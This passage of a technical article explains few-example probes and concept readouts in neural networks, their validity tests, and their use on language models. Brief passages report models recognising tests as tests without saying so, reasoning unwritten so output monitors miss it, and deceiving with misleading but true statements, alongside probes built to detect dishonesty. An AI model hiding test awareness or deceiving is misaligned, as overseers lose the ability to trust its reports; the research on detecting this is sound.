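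More labels can't close this gap, because signal–noise overlap makes the mean-difference probe err 26% of the time even with perfect prototypes. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no readout, linear or nonlinear, can do better than LDA.

FCM does about as badly as the mean-difference probe. Its cut-offs are about 2.65 for neuron 1 and 1.20 for neuron 2. Neuron 2 is active for 95% of doors, but neuron 1 for only 47%, so the single available pair misses more than half of the doors, and the overall error is 28%. The variant of FCM that counts single neurons does much better. It gives neuron 1 half the weight of neuron 2, because neuron 1 is active in half as many positive examples, and with a threshold of 0.5 it misclassifies only about 4% of images. Counting single neurons therefore offers some protection against unreliable ones without estimating the covariance.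 The original version could also do better in a larger network, where it could pair neuron 2 with another reliable neuron.

### Estimating the noise

With two neurons, LDA needs only a rough estimate of the noise. If a user assumes variances of 4.5 and 0.5, one twice its true value and the other half, the error rises to only 3%.

With 256 neurons, Σ has 32,896 distinct entries. Ten labelled images, five per class, can vary around their class averages in at most eight independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 248 directions is zero, so the formula fails because it divides by that variance.

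A common remedy is to add a constant to every variance. Adding 1 in the example gives the weights (0.2, 1.6) and an error of 3.6%. As the constant grows, the result approaches the mean-difference probe, so the user can choose how far to trust the estimated covariance. Another remedy is to estimate only the 256 variances and treat the neurons as independent.

Unlabelled images, which FCM already needs for its cut-offs, can also help estimate the direction of LDA's weights. Their covariance combines the within-class noise with the variation that arises because some images contain doors and others don't. If there are just two classes with the same covariance, this extra variation lies exactly along the difference between the means, so it changes the length of LDA's weights but not their direction. In the example, the total variances are 10 and 1.25, with a covariance of 1. The resulting weights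 are about 0.043 and 1.57, and their ratio is still 1 to 36.

With few labels, though, the estimated difference between the prototypes contains errors. The total covariance includes the true difference between doors and other images as if it were noise, so it shrinks the useful part of the estimate more than it shrinks some of the errors. In the example, it shrinks the true difference by an extra factor of about 5. If only 1% of the images contained doors, the factor would be about 1.2, so unlabelled data are safer to use for rare concepts.

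### Fitting the boundary directly

Logistic regression, the common fitting method that turns scores into probabilities, doesn't estimate Σ, and neither does the support vector machine (SVM) that Clay and colleagues compared with FCM. Both can still learn to give a noisy neuron less weight if the noise shows up in the labelled examples.

When there are more neurons than examples, many boundaries usually separate the examples perfectly, and which one you get depends on the method. Most implementations of logistic regression penalise the sum of the squared weights. If this penalty is very strong and there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the weights point in the direction of the mean difference. With a weaker penalty, they can point elsewhere. So with only a few labels, logistic regression and the mean-difference probe can be almost the same readout.

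### Sparse probes

A sparse probe uses only a few neurons. One way to build it is to penalise the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Another is to rank the neurons by how well each separates the examples, then fit a probe to the top few.

In the example, a probe on neuron 2 alone is wrong 2.3% of the time, slightly more often than LDA, while a probe on neuron 1 alone is wrong 37% of the time. The class means differ by 2 for both neurons, so the ranking of neurons has to take the noise into account.

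This success depends on the noise lining up with a neuron. After the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example of doors, windows and keys, the class means differ by (2.83, 0) and both neurons have a variance of about 4.6. The best single neuron now errs 26% of the time, while LDA's error remains 2%. LDA gives the second neuron almost as much weight as the first, even though the second neuron's average is the same for both classes. The noise in the two neurons is strongly correlated, so LDA can use the second to cancel most of the noise in the first.

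If concepts don't correspond to individual neurons, the user can fit a sparse probe to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes these features as a large set of directions, chosen so that each representation is a combination of just a few.

Five positive and five negative examples are enough to choose from a million features only because the features are rarely active. If each were active for half of all inputs, about 1,000 of them would match all ten labels by chance. If each is active for only 1% of inputs, the five positive examples rule out practically every unrelated feature.

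Training the autoencoder takes a lot of unlabelled data and computing power. The autoencoder may also lack a feature for the user's concept, in which case the probe has to build the concept from several other features.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it fits | Negatives needed? | Assumption about the encoding | Survives a rotation? | As labels grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCM | Counts of active pairs; keeps the top N | Only to set the threshold | The concept reliably activates the same few pairs, and other things don't | No | Soon levels off, once the top pairs settle |
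| Mean-difference probe | Two averages | Yes, though unlabelled inputs can stand in | The centres are far apart compared with the noise between them | Yes | Levels off; error from overlap remains |
| LDA | Two averages and a covariance | Yes | Both classes have similarly shaped clouds | Yes, with the full covariance | Poor at first, then excellent if the assumption holds |
| Logistic regression or SVM | One weight per neuron and a constant | Yes | A flat boundary separates the classes | Yes, with the usual squared penalty | Keeps improving for longest |
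| Sparse probe | A choice of neurons or features, and their weights | Usually | A few neurons or features carry the concept | No for neurons; yes for autoencoder features if their directions rotate too | Improves until the choice settles |

FCM's independence from negatives is a smaller advantage than it looks in the table, because the mean-difference probe can also find its weights from positive examples and unlabelled data. Suppose a user compares images of doors with random unlabelled images, 10% of which also contain doors. The average of the random images then lies a tenth of the way from the non-door average to the door prototype. This shortens the mean difference by 10% but leaves its direction unchanged. Like FCM, the probe needs labelled negatives only to choose and test the cut-off.

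### FastCAV

The modern method most similar to FCM's quick, one-pass approach is a way of computing concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are directions in representation space that stand for concepts. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018. They trained an SVM to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and used its weights as the CAV.

Researchers then used CAVs to study how a concept affects an image network's answers. For each image of a zebra, the test calculates whether a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The result is the share of zebra images where the score would rise. To check that this share isn't due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation with many sets of random images, training a new SVM for each set.

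*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the SVM with averages. It subtracts the average representation of all the images, concept and random together, from the average for the concept images, then scales the result to length 1. For the earlier prototypes of coatis (4, 1) and numbats (0, 3), the overall average is (2, 2) if there are equally many images of each. Subtracting it from the coati prototype gives (2, −1), which points in the same direction as the mean difference, (4, −2).

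FastCAV always gives the direction of the difference between the two sets' means, even if the sets differ in size. Their sizes do affect the boundary, because FastCAV places it at the overall average. With 10 concept images and 90 random ones, the boundary lies nine tenths of the way from the concept mean to the random mean, so FastCAV wrongly classifies many random images as concept images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV matches LDA if both classes follow bell curves, the sets are equally large and the noise is the same in every direction. The noisy neuron violates the last condition. They link FastCAV to the SVM through an older result, that an SVM is equivalent to LDA applied only to its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary. When there are far more activations than examples, most examples become support vectors. In the tests, 52–88% of the concept images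 and 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones were support vectors. The SVM is then close to LDA on the full set, and therefore close to FastCAV if the conditions for FastCAV to match LDA also hold.

The experiments covered 48 visual patterns, with 60 images of each and 60 random images per comparison. FastCAV was up to 63.6 times faster than the SVM, and 46.4 times faster on average. For a layer with about a million activations, it took 6 seconds instead of 252. The speedup matters for large vision networks, but any of these methods is fast enough for the maze agent's 256 neurons.

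FastCAV's average accuracy ranged from 82% to 95% across eight image networks. The SVM took too long to finish on one of them. On the other seven, it scored between 81% and 93%, and FastCAV was slightly ahead on six. The two methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

A smaller comparison included more methods. Averaged over the eight networks, FastCAV and the SVM were both about 90% accurate, logistic regression was 91% accurate, and plain LDA was only 79% accurate. LDA was the least accurate method on seven networks and the most accurate on the eighth. Its poor results are to be expected, because it had to estimate the covariance of hundreds of thousands of activations from 120 examples. Sparse logistic regression was as accurate as ordinary logistic regression on every network.

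Some individual results differ much more than the averages. For one concept in one layer of a vision transformer, FastCAV was 55% accurate and the SVM was 95% accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the noise there was very uneven across directions. Gaps of more than 25 percentage points occurred in 2.8% of cases, but FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two thirds of these.

FastCAV's directions also changed less when the researchers drew new random images. However, they kept the concept images fixed, so this doesn't show how much the direction would change with a different handful of positive examples. They recommend using at least 60 examples per concept. Sorscher and colleagues did very well with five, using the same kind of direction, but they distinguished one category of object from another. They also used 2,048 activations for ResNet50, whereas FastCAV used about 100,000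 from the end of the same network, with separate values for each part of the image.

### Readouts without labelled examples

Some methods build a CAV from a word instead of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe versions that start from a model trained on both images and text, which represents the word "striped" and images of stripes in a shared space. A learned mapping then converts the word's representation into a vector in the layer under study. The user needs no images of stripes, but the CAV depends on this mapping and on what the first model associates with the word.

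For language models, the weights can come from the network itself. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons' outputs, measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect what the model is likely to output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve on it with the J++ lens, which sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readouts. The J++ lens still applies one linear map per layer, but in their tests it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning better than the J-lens did. They describe the work as preliminary.

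Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) go further and translate a representation into a description. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model, one that turns the representation into text and one that tries to rebuild the representation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two copies together to rebuild the representation as accurately as possible. They used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model recognised some tests as tests without mentioning it. Other methods supported these findings.

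An NLA can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label, which no probe can do. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activity than from the original text.

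But the descriptions also contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. Another model, which saw only the descriptions, identified properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the descriptions' individual claims. One NLA trained by the researchers produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" for a text that gave a person's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A wrong name can still help the second copy rebuild the representation, so training doesn't necessarily remove it. An unsupported claim might also reflect something in the model's activity that isn't in the text, but the test can't establish that.

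More training doesn't solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training also made the descriptions less informative about some things, including the period of a book. However, briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, whereas a linear probe only computes a weighted sum.

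Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is nevertheless investing in methods that inspect a model's activity. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitors that only read a model's output may therefore miss more. Lindsey says tools that inspect activity can already catch some problems that output monitors miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

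### Which method to choose

With a few positive examples and plenty of unlabelled data, the mean-difference probe is usually the safest starting point. It doesn't depend on the neuron axes, has almost nothing to tune, and did about as well as fitted classifiers in the FastCAV tests.

FCM is more attractive when the network's activity is sparse and the concept depends on a combination of neurons. The user can check sparsity without labels by measuring what share of neurons is active on each input. A share of about 3%, as in the maze agent, is promising, while 40% is too high. FCM also produces a short list of neuron pairs that a researcher can examine one by one. A sparse probe is similarly easy to inspect and can use negative weights, so it's the better choice if there are enough labelled negatives to show which neurons are evidence against the concept.

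LDA with a stabilised covariance is worth using once the mean-difference probe has stopped improving and there are many unlabelled inputs from the same source. With hundreds of labels, logistic regression or an SVM can learn the useful corrections directly. NLAs are most useful before there are any labels, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. If an NLA's description includes a possible concept, the researcher can collect a few verified examples and fit a probe that takes little compute to monitor it.

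## What does a probe's accuracy prove about the network?

If a probe is accurate on held-out examples, the representation must contain something that correlates with the labels. Researchers disagree about what else the accuracy proves. Most of the debate has concerned probes fitted to thousands of labels. Some of the objections are much weaker when a probe is fitted to only five, and others are more serious.

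### Ten examples can fit any labels

Many language models with about 8 billion parameters use representations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on such a representation classifies ten labelled examples perfectly if

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for each example i, where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. These are ten equations with 4,097 unknowns (the weights and b). They have a solution for all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten examples, provided that the examples are in general position. Here, this means that no representation is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, which is almost always true of real activations. The same argument works for up to 4,097 examples.

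*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted a logistic regression probe to ResNet50's activations for each of 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. The probes classified every training image correctly. On new images, they averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A simpler readout can have the same problem. Suppose ten representations have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, and we randomly label five positive and the other five negative. In a mean-difference probe, each example contributes a fifth of its representation to its class's prototype. The positives therefore score 0.2 and the negatives −0.2, so the probe separates the random labels perfectly.

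Accuracy on held-out examples would stay near 50%, because memorisation can improve it only if the test repeats something from the training examples.

### Control tasks

Text tests often reuse words from the training examples, so a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the representation doesn't group nouns together. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn these labels word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

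A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got much of its accuracy from memorising words.

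The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

They also reduced the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real pattern takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. In the task of finding which word another word depends on, smaller training sets made the probes considerably less accurate.

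The original control task is of little use with five labels, because hardly any of the test words would have appeared in training and every probe would score near chance on the random labels. A useful control has to base its random labels on something that the few training examples share with the test examples. In the maze, a researcher could give each room a random label, fit a probe to a few frames and test it on other frames from the same rooms. If the probe did well, it could recognise rooms, and held-out frames from those rooms would be a poor test of whether a probe detects doors.

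*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls in this targeted way. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than their shuffled versions. The gap averaged 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B, so the probes must have picked up more than position.

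### Is "learning the task" a real objection?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe can learn a task only from information in the representation. They therefore reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has merely learned the task. To estimate how much information the representation contains about a property, they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

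By this measure, the language model BERT's representations yielded a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than a control that identified the word without its context in only five of eleven languages. A sentence, like the maze agent's camera image, already contains all the information in its representation, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a better definition of how *easily* a probe can extract a property.

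A probe's success on a control task depends partly on how well the representation preserves the identity of words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, high enough to make it look unselective, but its accuracy fell when the model had random weights. If the probe alone were responsible for its score, it should have done equally well on any representation.

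Selectivity can't rule out a confound either. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But if every door in the data has a lamp, randomizing the labels breaks their link with lamps as well as with doors, so a probe that detects lamps would be just as selective as one that detects doors.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from representations by how short a message can convey the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first few labels uncompressed. Both then fit the same probe to those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They refit the probe to all the labels sent so far and repeat the process.

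Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gave probability p. That is 0.15 bits if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave 0.1. A probe that needs most of the data before it predicts well therefore produces a longer message than one that learns quickly, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test with a larger probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones, but the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). The real labels had the shorter message in all ten probe settings tested on this layer, while the random labels had the higher accuracy in eight.

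Learning from a few examples is evidence of a strong pattern, so accuracy from five labelled examples is harder to attribute to the probe alone than the same accuracy from 50,000.

The method gives a guarantee even for small samples. If labels are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose Alice sends the first two of ten labels for one bit each. If the probe then gives each of the other eight correct labels a probability of 0.9, the message takes 3.2 bits instead of 10. Random labels would allow a saving this large less than 1% of the time. But the guarantee only excludes chance, and lamps could produce the same saving as doors.

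*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) suggests that these measures are more similar than the dispute implies. Selectivity is nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' measure if it is calculated from the probabilities a probe assigns instead of its accuracy.

### How a probe comes to rely on a confound

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use lamps even if doors alone are enough to classify every example. An SVM will use other features if they help with the examples closest to its boundary.

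Suppose a representation has one neuron for doors and one for lamps, and the training set contains these four images.

| Image | Door neuron | Lamp neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Faint door with a lamp | 1 | 1 |
| Clear door without a lamp | 3 | −1 |
| Door-like panel without a lamp | −1 | −1 |
| Bare wall with a lamp | −3 | 1 |

The door neuron alone classifies all four images correctly, and the nearest images are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The lamp neuron alone classifies only two correctly. The SVM still gives both neurons equal weight, because this increases the distance to the nearest images to 1.41. A faint door without a lamp, (1, −1), then scores 0 and lies on the boundary.

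The mean-difference probe does better here because its prototypes are (2, 0) for doors and (−2, 0) for the rest, so lamps get no weight. But it loses this advantage if lamps really are more common near doors. If 99 of 100 doors have a lamp, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas an SVM could move its boundary to fit it.

A small set of examples contains few such exceptions, and often none. If 90% of doors have lamps, there is a 59% chance that five random doors all have lamps. With 50 doors, the chance is about 0.5%. A user with five labelled examples may therefore have no evidence that doors and lamps are different things.

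### Probes for horses, trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can perform by relying on confounds. They first fitted an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", then collected images without horses that the probe classified as horses. They fitted a second probe using 50 of these false positives as the positive examples, so none of the images labelled "horse" contained one.

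Across the 148 concepts, these deliberately misaligned probes detected the intended object with 74% accuracy, while the ordinary probes reached 81%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on confounds, but some of the similarity between the two probes comes from how they selected the images. Suppose the first probe had found a perfect direction for horses, and a few images without horses happened to lie far along it. A second probe fitted to those images would find much the same direction, even though the first hadn't relied on any confound. Some false positives may also share real parts of a horse's appearance, such as legs and fur.

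The visualisations give clearer evidence of confounds. The direction for "car" also responded to vegetation and stretches of road, and subtracting the component it shared with the misaligned direction made these features much less prominent. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

The researchers also propose three kinds of measure for how well a direction matches its concept:

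- **Hard accuracy** is accuracy after replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. It was 55% for the fitted probes, down from 83% on the original images. For mean-difference probes, accuracy fell from 80% to 54%.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the positive contributions to a probe's score that come from inside the object's outline. It was only 0.16 for the fitted probes. Probes trained to match the outlines reached 0.23.
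- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image, moves the representation along the probe's direction. A value of 1 means that the change doesn't affect the score.

Hard accuracy is the most useful measure for exposing reliance on backgrounds, but the probe may not be the only cause of the errors. An object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unnatural, and some of the objects filled as little as 1% of the image, so the network itself may represent these images badly.

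High robustness is even less conclusive. In a space of about 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any change, so it would score about 0.997, higher than most of the fitted probes, despite detecting nothing.

When the researchers increased the training set from 10 to 250 examples per class, fitted probes kept improving, but mean-difference probes did not. The researchers, too, recommend the mean difference when labels are scarce, although its hard accuracy is low, which shows that it doesn't protect against confounds.

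### Truth and negation

With a language model, changing one word can serve the same purpose as swapping an image's background. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. Following an earlier method, they used small neural networks rather than linear probes, and trained them on the model's activations for statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. They then tested the probes on scientific facts.

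On three late layers of LLaMA 30b, the probes were 81–83% accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. The probes may have responded mainly to whether orbiting the sun is associated with the earth, and only slightly to the word "doesn't".

Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60% when the researchers added the original versions of the facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data.

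They also list properties that would have fitted the original labels about as well as truth did, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Some of these are hard to exclude with any number of labels. A researcher must know whether a statement is true to label it, so the labelled statements will mostly be ones that people can easily verify. Adding more statements of this kind won't distinguish truth from common belief. The choice of examples therefore matters more than their number, and a small set with negations could be more informative than a large one without them.

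Training a probe without labels doesn't remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation without specifying which is true. The probe was only 50–57% accurate. On the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

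Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

Networks often retain information that their training task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

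To test whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and watch what the network does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. The usual way to remove a property is to fit a linear probe, scale its weights to a length of 1 and subtract the part of each representation that lies along them:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if the probe's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8) and the network's activation is h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2, and subtracting 2w from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). After each input's activation is projected this way, the probe's weighted sum is always 0. Researchers then fit a new probe to what remains and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

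This test can mislead if the probe relied on a confound. In the earlier table, the SVM's direction gives equal weight to doors and lamps. Removing that direction turns the faint door with a lamp from (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the lamp too. An agent that navigates only by lamps would then behave differently, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses doors.

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained in a way that prevented them from using the concept. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the irrelevant concept was the presence of negation words. Removing the concept should have changed nothing. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to remove it, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

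A removal test that doesn't change the network's output is also hard to interpret, especially with few labels. If the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, removing it leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the concept's signal. The network can still use what remains, or a second copy of the information elsewhere. A null result is therefore meaningful only if a new, well-trained probe can't find the concept after the removal.

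Researchers can also *add* a direction, which is called steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average negative example to the average positive one. They measured how far steering a transcript shifted the model's yes-or-no answer to a question about it, such as whether the situation was high-stakes. A shift of 1 means the answer moved from the typical answer for a negative example to the typical answer for a positive one.

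Logistic regression detected high-stakes situations in real conversations better than the mean difference did, with an AUC of 0.774 compared with 0.737. But when the directions were used for steering at a strength of 2, the mean-difference direction shifted the answer by 1.34 and the logistic-regression direction by only 0.32. Detection worked best at layer 20 of 32, and steering worked best in layers 6 to 10. The pattern was similar for deception but not for sycophancy, so it isn't a general rule. Still, these results show that the most accurate probe may be a poor guide to which activity affects the model's answers.

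The effect also depended on what the researchers measured. The shift of 1.34 barely changed the replies the model wrote in these conversations. Another model rated the replies for high-stakes awareness, and the average rose from 1.67 out of 10 without steering to 2.38 with it. These averages cover only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgements.

A successful steering experiment shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the network ordinarily relies on it, since a strong push can create activity that never occurs naturally. Levinstein and Herrmann cite three conditions for calling a pattern a representation: it must carry information about the property, the network must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. If the door pattern appears when the maze agent faces a painting of a door, and the agent walks into the painting, this is better evidence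 that the network uses the pattern than any number of correct detections.

### The balance for fast concept mapping

FCM can memorise much less than a linear probe. Suppose no two of five positive examples share an active pair. With the maze settings (ten pairs and a 20% threshold), each kept pair then has a weight of 0.1, so an image needs three of them to pass. Ten pairs can cover at most three images, so FCM would fail to recognise at least two of its own examples. A linear probe would fit all five. If FCM recognises all five, some of them must share a pair, so even its result on the training examples carries a little information.

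But the shared pair may have nothing to do with doors. For example, a pair that responds to the floor might be active in 90% of all images, with or without a door. It would then have a 59% chance of being active in all five examples, which would give it the highest possible count. FCM doesn't compare door images with other images when it builds a definition. A mean-difference probe does, and it would give the floor pair almost no weight because the pair's average is the same in both groups.

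Sparse activity reduces this risk in the maze agent. Its most active neuron was active in 55% of frames, so no pair can be active more often than that. Even a pair at this limit would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in all five examples if it were unrelated to doors. In a network with denser activity, FCM would need a correction. The user could measure how often each pair appears in the unlabelled images used to set the cut-offs, and drop any pair that is nearly as frequent there as in the positive examples.

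This correction can't remove the pairs for "lamp" if lamps mostly appear beside doors. Those pairs would then be rare in general and frequent in the positive examples, just like the pairs for "door". To tell the two concepts apart, the user needs images of doors without lamps or lamps without doors. FCM could learn only from the doors without lamps, which would lower the counts of the lamp pairs.

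## How well do few-example probes work on large language models?

A probe on a language model can learn to detect spam or dishonest answers from ten or fewer positive examples, as long as the new texts resemble the labelled ones. Probes often do much worse on texts from new sources, even with thousands of labels. No study seems to have tested FCM itself on a large language model. Most use linear probes, prototype readouts or autoencoder features.

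### From one representation to many

The maze agent produces one list of activations per image, while a language model produces one per token, so a 1,000-token conversation has 1,000 lists at each layer. A probe that scores each token therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, which researchers call pooling.

The simplest rule for combining a probe's token scores into one score for a message is to take their mean. With a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the representations and scoring the average. Suppose a probe scores ordinary tokens at −1 and each of the ten tokens that state a harmful request at 5. In a 20-token message, the mean is 2, so the probe detects the request. In a 1,000-token message, the mean is −0.94, close to the −1 of a harmless message. Another rule is to take the highest score, which is 5 in both messages.

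The highest score is 5 in both cases, but a single stray token can also produce that score. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless message causes a false alarm 0.2% of the time when it has 20 tokens and 9.5% of the time when it has 1,000.

Other rules lie between these two. A rolling mean averages each run of, for example, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. A single token scoring 5 among tokens scoring −1 then counts as only −0.4, while the ten-token request still counts as 5. An attention probe learns two directions, one that scores each token and one that sets how much weight the token gets.

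FCM would also need such a rule, and would have to compute the evidence for each token before pooling. If it counted a neuron as active whenever any single token activated it, long texts would match almost every definition. A neuron that activates at random on 3% of tokens has a 95% chance of activating at least once in a 100-token text.

*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied which tokens carry the signal for a concept, using labels for individual tokens, such as the words that express joy in a comment. Many tokens labelled with a concept scored no higher along the concept's direction than tokens from texts without the concept. A small group scored far higher, and most examples of a concept contained at least one of these.

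They turned this into a detector that reports a concept if any token in a text scores above a cut-off, which they set so that only the top few percent of the concept's tokens exceed it. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most examples and most of its detections are correct. On one sarcasm dataset, the detector scored 0.87 and the best alternative scored 0.74. On a second, the scores were 0.92 and 0.91. For emotions in online comments, the detector scored 0.46, compared with 0.19 using the mean over all tokens and 0.37 using a token picked at random.

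Goldberg and colleagues used extra labelled data to choose a separate cut-off for each concept. The best cut-off usually kept 2–10% of a concept's tokens in the emotion dataset and two image datasets, but about 40% in one of the sarcasm datasets. With only five labelled texts, the top few percent of tokens might all come from one text.

Some concepts depend on the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The three probes that use every token did best: the attention probe, the plain mean and a mean that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. A probe on the last token consistently did badly. The plain mean worked best with small training sets, probably because it has the least to learn. A user with a handful of labels can't compare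 all these probes on held-out data, so they have to choose one based on what they know about the concept.

### A few positives and thousands of negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether having many negative examples can make up for having few positive ones. In their first task, they fitted probes on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam, using between 1 and 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. They compared these probes with others fitted to equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails.

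The second task was to detect dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It used a benchmark in which a model is first asked a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressured to say something else. There were 340 negatives. In both tasks, the researchers kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that a probe's errors wouldn't just reflect the model's ignorance. This also makes the test easier than real monitoring, which would include cases where the model doesn't know the answer.

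They tried 13 designs, each combining a probe with a pooling rule, and repeated each test with 10 random selections of examples. The table shows how much the additional negatives changed the average result of the five designs with the highest AUC. "Caught" is the share of positives that a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Caught, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Caught, 50–150 positives |
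|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

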